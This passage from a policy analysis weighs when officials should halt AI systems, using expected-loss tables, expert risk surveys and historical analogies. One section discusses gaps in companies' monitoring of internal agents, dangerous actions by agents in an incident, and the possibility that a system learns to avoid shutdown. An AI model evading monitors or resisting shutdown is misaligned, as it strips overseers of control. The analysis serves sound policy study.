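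In October, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's risk report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A separate METR study that month found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

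METR's conclusion supports waiting for now, because systems with limited abilities are probably easier to stop. It gives much less support to waiting until the evidence changes. If the risk is low because models have limited abilities, it will rise as they improve, and current methods might not show the increase. Both reviews also described the situation in July but appeared three months later, which is slow for an emergency. METR's earlier pilot with four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered a single month.

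OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its products on records of the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. The system was not in use during the test. Detection might therefore improve a good deal if companies used their existing tools everywhere, although a known incident is easier to detect than a new kind of failure.

### What weaker warnings do to the case for waiting

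The worked example can show how much each of these weaknesses matters. Halting at once has an expected loss of 7 units in every row below, because it doesn't depend on the test.

| What the month of waiting brings | Suspend, then restart unless officials act on a warning | Continue, and halt if officials act on a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original test, with officials acting on every warning | 4.83 | 6.94 |
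| The same test, but officials dismiss half of all warnings | 8.25 | 8.47 |
| A test that catches 60% of real dangers, not 90% | 7.22 | 8.13 |
| Only an incident count, which doubles half the time if the danger is real and a quarter of the time if it isn't | 8.51 | 9.26 |

In the last three rows, a full halt now is the best choice. Suspension, like continuing, does badly because officials fail to recognise the danger and restart dangerous systems. Suspension is better than a full halt only if the test catches at least 63% of real dangers or, with the original test, if officials act on at least 68% of warnings. Letting the systems run during the test is better than a full halt only if officials act on at least 98% of warnings.

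Nobody knows the real percentages, and OpenAI's four warnings are far too few to estimate them, but those warnings make 98% look very optimistic. Officials could reduce the harm from a missed warning by requiring positive evidence of safety before a restart, but they would then have to accept more false alarms.

### How quickly the window might close

A slow response matters less if the window stays open for years. Gan's model borrows its 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals. The figure is a judgement about takeoff speed, the forecasters' term for how quickly AI would go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts.

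Google DeepMind described slower progress in October 2026, when it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October report is therefore weak evidence that progress will stay slow.

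In the worked example, waiting for the test is better than halting at once only if the late halt has at least a 39% chance of working. If that chance falls steadily from 80% to zero, officials have to act before about half the window has passed.

| Time until a halt can no longer work | Latest time to halt after a warning |
| --- | --- |
| 2 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 3 months |
| 18 months | 9 months |
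| 5 years | 2.5 years |

A one-month test followed by a 55-day delay, the longest in OpenAI's case, takes 85 days. That is short enough for an 18-month window but much too long for a two-month one. A six-month window would leave about a week to spare.

The takeoff estimate probably overstates the time available. A system might learn to avoid being shut down well before it could outperform top experts at everything, so the chance to halt it could end early in the 18 months. Slow progress does not guarantee more time either, since someone could steal a model's weights at any time. DeepMind's findings make waiting more reasonable for dangers that grow with AI's abilities, but not for a model that may soon spread beyond anyone's control.

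### The cost of delay in the Covid-19 pandemic

Nobody has measured how much harm delay causes in an AI emergency, but epidemiologists have estimated it for a pandemic. In *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, first released in May 2020, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University modelled how the virus spread within and between American counties. They fitted the model to recorded cases and deaths, then ran it again with the spring restrictions starting earlier.

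About 65,000 people had died by May 3. In the model, about 36,000 fewer would have died if the same restrictions had begun one week earlier, and about 54,000 fewer if two weeks earlier. Each week of delay therefore more than doubled the deaths, because infections were growing exponentially when the restrictions began.

If the chance of halting AI fell as fast, halving every week, it would drop from 80% to 5% in four weeks. Continuing until the monthly test would then have an expected loss of 10.09 units, slightly more than the loss from never halting. To keep the 40% chance assumed in the worked example, engineers would have to finish the test within a week. Suspension would still have an expected loss of 4.83 units, as long as it stopped the spread while the test ran.

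The Covid-19 figures come from a simulation of earlier restrictions, so they can't be checked against real events. The estimates rest on the assumption that people would have obeyed the restrictions just as readily before many had died. The earlier of the two alternative starting dates, March 1, was only a day after the United States announced its first death from the disease. The estimates also stop in early May, so some of the deaths counted as avoided might only have been delayed, and they leave out the harm done by an extra week or two of restrictions.

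The comparison with AI is also limited because Covid-19 was already spreading, and the researchers could later reconstruct its growth from cases and deaths. An AI danger might spread much faster or not at all, and there is no similar record from which to calculate its speed. The pandemic is good evidence that a week can matter enormously once something harmful is multiplying, but we can't infer from it whether officials facing a suspected AI danger are in that position.

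## What probability to act on when experts differ by orders of magnitude

The worked example assumes a 1% chance of catastrophe. Real officials would need a source for that number, and published estimates fall on both sides of the 0.625% halt threshold. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 10.

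### How far the estimates diverge

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on such questions in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 169 forecasters took part over four months. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed with one another, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and a quarter giving 12% or more.

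The institute later had 22 people who disagreed about the danger work through their differences, a method called adversarial collaboration. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports an even wider gap, partly because the organisers chose people for their opposing views.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
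| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Sceptical group, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, adversarial collaboration | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date | 5% (median) |
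| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same question as the researchers | 40–60% (median) |

The researchers' answers varied widely around their median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, with a mean of 16.2%. The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which warns that the audience chose to attend and that its question specified "unimpeded" AI progress.

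Some people at AI companies give even higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several from autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

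How a question is asked can affect the answer more than who is asked. As titotal recounts, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. A follow-up survey gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Experts are probably less easily swayed, but we can't assume they are immune.

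### Matching a forecast to the decision

The word "catastrophe" also covers losses of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities within five years at 21.5%, where a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Since $100 billion is roughly a tenth of a unit, a 5-unit halt would cost about fifty times as much as the smallest financial loss the study counted as a catastrophe.

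A forecast of the risk through 2100 mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet, but officials can only halt the ones running now. The AI experts' 3% would be about 0.04% a year if spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022. An even spread is surely wrong, since the danger depends on how capable AI becomes, but using the full 3% in the halt formula would be a much worse mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made the forecast that best matches the worked example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who make regular forecasts. In May and June 2026 they estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. If everyone's death is a loss of 11,800 units, the death of a tenth of the population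 is a loss of about 1,180, close to the 1,000 in the worked example. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for two scenarios.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2030 are the most relevant to a halt, and the threshold of 0.625% lies between them.

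### Why debate changed so few minds

The 2022 tournament offered money for persuading others, but few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds. In follow-up work, the organisers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

Superforecasters expect serious harm from AI at least as much as the experts do. In the 2026 forecasts, they gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62%. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists also agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before one killed a tenth of humanity, a question that laboratory studies of AI models can't settle.

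Two experts who accept the same evidence can still disagree widely about a risk. Suppose one puts the risk at 0.01% and the other at 10%, and both see a warning from the test in the worked example. Each multiplies their odds by nine, which raises the first expert's estimate to 0.09% and the second's to 50%. Their odds still differ by a factor of about 1,100.

However, the two experts may agree on what to do long before they agree on the probability. After a second independent warning, the sceptic puts the probability at 0.8% and the other expert puts it at 90%. If a halt still had an 80% chance of working, both estimates would be above the threshold for halting.

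### Combining two estimates

Officials who can't wait for experts to agree may try to combine their estimates. The arithmetic mean of 0.01% and 10% is 5.0%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which treats a tenfold difference between small risks much like a tenfold difference between large ones. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the pooled odds of *n* experts are

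(*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here the odds are 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 9, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 300, a probability of 0.33%. The two averages fall on opposite sides of the halt threshold. Officials can also give the experts unequal weights, and by choosing among these methods they can justify any option in the worked example.

| How officials combine 0.01% and 10% | Combined risk | Best choice by expected loss |
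| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 5.0% | Full halt now |
| Arithmetic mean, 90% of the weight on the lower estimate | 1.0% | Suspend, test, restart if the result is clear |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 0.33% | Continue, test, halt after a warning |
| Geometric mean of odds, 90% of the weight on the lower estimate | 0.02% | Never halt |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the experts hold rival theories and officials think each is equally likely to be right. Expected loss is proportional to the risk, so averaging the losses under the two theories gives the same result as using the average risk. But the lower estimate barely affects the mean. If the sceptic said one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the mean would still be 5.0%, so one alarmed expert can be enough to justify a halt.

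The geometric mean has the opposite weakness. A sceptic's estimate of one in a billion would pull the pooled risk down to 0.001%, and an estimate of zero would make it zero regardless of the other estimates.

The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whichever way officials account for new evidence. After one warning, they get 2.9% whether they update the pooled figure or update each expert's figure and then pool. With the arithmetic mean, the first method gives 32% and the second 25%. But both give 32% if officials using the second method also raise the weight on the expert who considered the warning more likely, in this case from 50% to 64%. The arithmetic mean is therefore the better choice for a decision based on expected loss, provided that officials choose the weights carefully.

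Counting how many experts hold each view is a poor way to weight their estimates, because experts read the same papers and one another's forecasts. Kauk's study, an extreme case, put the researchers' question to 241 AI language models. The middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, so 241 of them may be little more informative than one.

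### Allowing for a mistaken argument

A very low estimate usually rests on an argument that the danger can't arise, and the argument may be wrong. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg made this point about the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. They separated the risk into two parts:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(argument sound) × *P*(catastrophe if sound) + *P*(argument unsound) × *P*(catastrophe if unsound)

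Suppose the risk is the sceptic's 0.01% if the sceptic's argument is sound, and 10% if it isn't. With a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1%. That is a hundred times the sceptic's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound. Officials would have to be about 94% sure that the argument was sound to prefer never halting to an immediate full halt.

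The same correction affects high estimates much less. If the argument for a 10% risk has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk is 0.01% if it is wrong, the overall estimate only falls to about 5%.

The last number in the formula, the risk if the argument fails, is difficult to choose. In titotal's essay, a hypothetical friend who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, to avoid seeming overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high. Admitting that an argument might be wrong is likewise not a reason to put the risk at 10%.

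Estimates that multiply the probabilities of several uncertain steps need a different correction. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates examines the claim that a catastrophe requires several steps, such as people building advanced AI, failing to align it, and letting it gain enough power to do harm. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%. After allowing for the uncertainty in each step, Bates's best estimate fell to 1.6%, and herated the chance that the true risk is below 3% as better than even.

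To see why in a simpler case, suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%.

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |

The average risk is 12.5%, but the risk is lower than that in seven cases out of eight, because a single unlikely step makes the whole sequence unlikely. Officials who must decide at once, without knowing which case they are in, should still use 12.5%, since the rare dangerous case accounts for most of the expected loss. Bates's finding matters more if they can learn which case they are in before deciding.

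The result also assumes that the steps are independent. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won the nomination, and the most likely flaw in the estimate was that it ignored that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next. If the three steps in the table were either all likely or all unlikely, the average risk would be 36.5%.

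### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use any of these figures because forecasters have no sound way to produce them. There are no past cases to count. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often a huge one will strike, but no comparable theory covers AI progress and governance. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think those in the 2022 tournament mostly speculated as anyone might.

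A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports anything below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Yet showing reliably that the other was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. If one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 1% and another at 0.01%, and the threshold for a halt lies between them, officials can't use past scores to decide which estimate to believe.

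Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They criticise the survey of AI researchers because those who answer may differ from those who don't. The survey's organisers disagree, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify it. That may be a fair rule for public debate, but it doesn't help officials estimate the risk.

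A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, replied that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which raises the question of how much. The product manager also noted that changes in a forecast can be informative. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, news articles contradicted one another about whether it would. The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11.

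This is a good defence of forecasting on questions where evidence arrives steadily and the answer is soon known. It does much less to show that anyone can tell a 0.01% risk of extinction from a 1% risk. But the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer work better for long-term planning than in an emergency, when officials who refuse to use a probability must still decide whether to halt.

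### What recent forecasts of AI progress reveal

If officials weight experts by their records, they have to decide which records count. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that anyone who used these estimates should prefer those of forecasting experts to those of AI experts, because past research had found that specialists predict less well. But Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

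Superforecasters and AI experts have both made large errors in forecasting AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

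Other forecasts held up. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for several AI tests were close to the results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast for 2025 was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low.

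The risk of catastrophe depends both on how capable AI becomes and on whether people keep control of it, and Todd's results are evidence only about capability. A superforecaster who gave a low risk because powerful AI seemed far off should now raise that estimate, but one who expected society to adapt in time has less reason to change theirs.

Suppose slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and someone raises the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 60%. Using the expert panel's figures for 2030, the risk of catastrophe rises from 0.17% to 0.63%, just above the halt threshold. That is enough to change the decision, but the risk rises less than fourfold, while many pairs of experts differ by a factor of 100 or more.

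### Finding the research that would change the decision

Officials may not need to settle on one probability. In break-even analysis, they calculate the probability at which two options are equally good and check whether the believable estimates lie on both sides of it. In the worked example, a full halt is best whether the risk is 5% or 10%, so officials can ignore a dispute between those estimates. A dispute between 0.1% and 1% is much smaller in percentage points but matters more, because never halting is best at 0.1% and suspending the systems for a test is best at 1%.

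Officials can use the same method to find out which research would be useful, by varying one input at a time and seeing whether the best choice changes. For example, they could compare a full halt now with never halting, giving equal weight to the experts who say 0.01% and 10%, for an arithmetic mean of 5.0%.

| Input that officials change | New combined risk | New threshold | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
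| None | 5.0% | 0.625% | Halt |
| The halt works 40% of the time, not 80% | 5.0% | 1.25% | Halt |
| The halt costs 15 units, not 5 | 5.0% | 1.9% | Halt |
| The 10% estimate gets 5% of the weight, not 50% | 0.51% | 0.625% | Never halt |

In this case, evidence about which expert to trust might change the decision, while better engineering studies of the halt or its cost probably would not. Bates similarly recommends spending more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and suggests starting with how likely AI alignment is to be easy.

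The pace of AI progress is another good candidate, because the panel's risk estimates of 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress call for different choices. If slow and rapid progress are equally likely, learning which to expect would reduce the expected loss in the worked example by about 0.7 units. Once officials knew that progress would be rapid, learning whether the risk was 1% or 3% would not reduce the expected loss further, since suspension is the best choice at both.

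The timing of the research can matter more than its subject. Suppose a study could establish for certain, in one month, whether 0.01% or 10% was right. If the systems kept running during that month, the expected loss would be 32.6 units, because a halt would be much less likely to work by the time officials knew they needed one. That is more than twice the 15 units expected from an immediate full halt. If officials suspended the systems during the study, the expected loss would be 13.4 units. If they had the answer before the emergency, it would be 12.6 units.

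## Whether decision-makers tend to halt too late or too early

Officials might agree on the probability and the rule and still make the wrong choice, because people may blame them more for halting too early than for halting too late, or the reverse. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this for vaccines, floods and epidemics. Hardly any of their evidence concerns AI, and much of it comes from students filling in questionnaires, so it can suggest which way officials might lean but not how far.

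### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) summarises the best-known evidence, a 1990 experiment by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. The researchers asked participants for the highest vaccine death rate they would accept.

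A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants gave a figure well below 9. These reluctant participants averaged about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. Their reluctance shrank sharply when the researchers added that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Ritov and Baron reported in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* that reluctance grew when the danger was confined to a "risk group" that no available test could identify, even though the overall risk was the same.

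Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, looked for the same bias in moral judgements. In one story, an amateur tennis player wants his opponent, the champion Ivan Lendl, to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while Lendl orders it. Of 57 students, 65% rated keeping quiet as less bad. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or stays silent, and 68% rated staying silent as less bad.

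Another of their experiments more closely resembles a decision about a halt. Participants played a public health official (and, in other versions, a doctor or a patient) facing an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would prevent that but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the official's decision to treat at 46 on average and the decision not to treat at −38. When the researchers swapped the two risks, not treating scored 62 and treating −68. Most people therefore favoured the safer option in both cases, but they rated the official about 23 points lower for acting than for not acting at the same relative risk. Across all three roles, they preferred the more dangerous inaction in 13% of comparisons and the more dangerous treatment in 2%. These results suggest that omission bias would mainly affect close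 decisions.

Some researchers doubt that omission bias is general. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) gave questionnaires to 103 students and 192 other adults. A clear majority chose to vaccinate when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced. Participants seemed to choose whatever they expected to regret least, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Baron and Ritov (2004) replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* with new data that still showed the bias. They conceded that some people lean towards action instead, but argued that a biased minority would be enough to cause concern.

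The moral judgements have replicated fairly well. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the tennis and accident stories with 313 Americans, each of whom saw one version of each story. Participants again rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation. But they expected the characters to regret inaction more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 results from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), with some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, so this research is better evidence of how the public would judge an official than of what the official would choose.

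The reluctant participants in the vaccine experiment treated one death from the vaccine as about as bad as two deaths from the flu. If officials in the worked example likewise gave the harm from halting double weight, a full halt would seem worse than never halting, at 12 units against 10, but they would still suspend the systems for a test. If they weighted that harm by more than about 2.4, they would leave the systems running during the test, and if they weighted it by more than 6.7, they would not halt even after a warning.

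### Which choice counts as doing nothing

Omission bias would seem to favour delay, because halting AI is an act and letting it run looks like an omission. But running AI also follows from earlier acts, such as a company putting a system into service or a ministry buying one. An official who approved a system last year and lets it run today is arguably imposing a risk on the public.

Philosophers disagree about whether the distinction between acts and omissions should matter. Spranca and colleagues follow Jonathan Bennett, who argued that it is hard to define and has no moral relevance once defined. Others hold that some harmful acts are worse than the matching omissions. If they are right, an official who gives deaths caused by a halt extra weight over deaths from failing to halt is not making a mistake. That defence is weaker for someone whose job is to protect the public, since the public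 expects them to act.

The way officials set up the decision may determine which choice feels like inaction. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron described scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted, and participants still preferred to do nothing. If permission to run an AI system lapsed every month unless officials renewed it, the same preference might favour stopping.

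Baron and Ritov concluded in 2004 that omission bias depends largely on whether a person causes the harm directly. If officials order a halt and patients die because a hospital's software has stopped, the order is a fairly direct cause of the deaths. If officials let the AI keep running and a catastrophe follows, people could instead blame the developer, a criminal or the system itself. Many of the students who excused the tennis player for staying silent reasoned in this way, pointing out that Lendl had chosen the dressing himself.

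A government can face the same problem when acting would reduce total harm. Baron and Ritov cite a 1972 argument against seeding hurricanes (dropping chemicals into the clouds to weaken the storm). Seeding might reduce overall damage, but the altered storm would hurt different people, and officials would be responsible for them. Halting AI would also change who gets hurt.

### Blame for a halt and blame for a catastrophe

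If officials in the worked example ordered an immediate full halt on 1,000 occasions, on average eight halts would prevent a catastrophe and two would fail to prevent one. The public would easily see the closed clinics and missed payments, but could not tell which eight of the 998 halts with no catastrophe afterwards had prevented one. A critic who called all 998 needless would be right about more than 99% of them, even though the policy has a lower expected loss than never halting.

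Career concerns can also make the two errors look more alike to an official than they are. In the worked example, the catastrophe is 200 times as bad as the halt, but an official could lose the same job over either. Suppose an official expects to be fired for halting unless the catastrophe happens anyway and proves the danger was real. The official also expects to be fired if a catastrophe follows a decision to continue. If *p* is the risk of catastrophe without a halt, the official loses the job with probability 1 − 0.2*p* after halting and *p* after continuing. An official who cared only about keeping the job would therefore halt only if the risk were above 83%, compared with the halt threshold of 0.625%. If the public forgave every false alarm and punished only catastrophes, the same official would halt at any risk, however small.

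An official who suspends the systems for a test also risks being judged harshly if the suspension turns out to have been unnecessary. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, asked people about a decision to change a production process. Participants preferred changing it to leaving it alone, but judged the change more harshly once they learned that leaving it alone would have worked out even better. In the worked example, the test clears the systems in 89% of cases, so an official who makes the best choice will usually receive evidence within a month that the interruption was unnecessary.

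Drug regulation is the usual example of fear of blame making officials too cautious. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. It was not on sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had delayed its approval by repeatedly asking for more evidence. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and in 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Critics such as the economist Milton Friedman argued that the incentives had become lopsided, because a regulator who approves a deadly drug makes the news, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it could have saved them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though others replied that the number had already been falling.

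Patients harmed by delay can draw attention to their situation. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures.

Few people would miss an AI system that was blocked before its release, just as few miss a drug they have never taken. Halting systems already in use is more like withdrawing a medicine that millions take every day. The people affected know at once what they have lost, and many of them run companies or hospitals that ministers listen to. Fear of blame therefore seems more likely to delay a halt than to hasten one, except just after a disaster, when officials fear being responsible for the next. In the worked example, officials who gave the loss from a catastrophe four times its proper weight would order the full 90-day halt when a suspension was enough.

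### The Year 2000 repairs

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention looks unnecessary, because the harm that would have justified it never happens. The standard example is the effort to fix the Y2K bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years fixing the affected code, at a worldwide cost usually estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion. When little went wrong on January 1, 2000, many people decided that the experts had exaggerated.

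The sceptics' best evidence is that Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and Britain, as did many small American businesses, yet few of them had serious trouble. Defenders of the repairs answer that these places depended less on old software, received products that suppliers had already fixed, and could copy solutions that others had paid for. A special committee of the US Senate concluded in February 2000 that the effort had averted a crisis.

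Engineers also had direct evidence that many of the faults were real, because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch what broke. Some of the faults they missed did harm. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Most likely, repairs to the most important systems were worth making, but organisations could have left many minor systems alone and fixed the few that failed.

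An AI halt would be harder to assess afterwards because nobody could observe whether the model would have caused a catastrophe if it had kept running, and there may be no country without a halt to compare against. Engineers could recover some of this evidence by examining the stopped systems and publishing what they found, including any faults that turned out to be harmless.

### What voters reward

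Elections give some idea of how the paradox affects politicians. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in those counties. Where the government spent more on relief after a disaster, the president's party gained votes. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

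Voters who favour relief over preparedness may be rewarding direct payments more than they are punishing spending on preparedness. They responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and ignored collective relief, such as money for clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is collective too. Short memories do not seem to be the explanation, because voters responded about as much to three years of relief spending as to relief in the last year before the election.

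Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Most people who distrusted the government also favoured prevention. Ballot measures to fund prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. The paper suggests that voters seldom hear about preparedness, whereas relief arrives while the media are covering the disaster. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research showing that state legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparedness.

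Both findings could be true, since people may want prevention and still fail to reward a politician for prevention they never noticed. Everybody would notice a halt, so that problem would hardly arise, and the main difficulty would be the price. Before the 2000 election, federal preparedness spending came to $1.59 per person over three years. A halt that cost 5% of a year's output would come to more than $4,000 per American, and support for flood walls is poor evidence that people would support a halt at that price.

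A disaster elsewhere can change what voters will pay for. Experts were warning of catastrophic floods in California's Central Valley by January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans that August. The following year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. The kill-switch proposals of 2026 likewise gathered pace after a summer of incidents. Anthropic's training delay in November is a small counterexample, since no incident prompted it, but the delay didn't take a working product away from anyone.

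### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The American government has also acted early against a pandemic that never came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) begins in January 1976, when a new strain of flu started to spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey. One recruit died, and the virus resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, advised that an administration could tolerate needless spending better than needless deaths. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

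More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but Neustadt and Fineberg record that the disease never reappeared. In December, officials stopped the programme after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes kills. Sencer lost his job in February. Later studies estimated the extra risk of the syndrome at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

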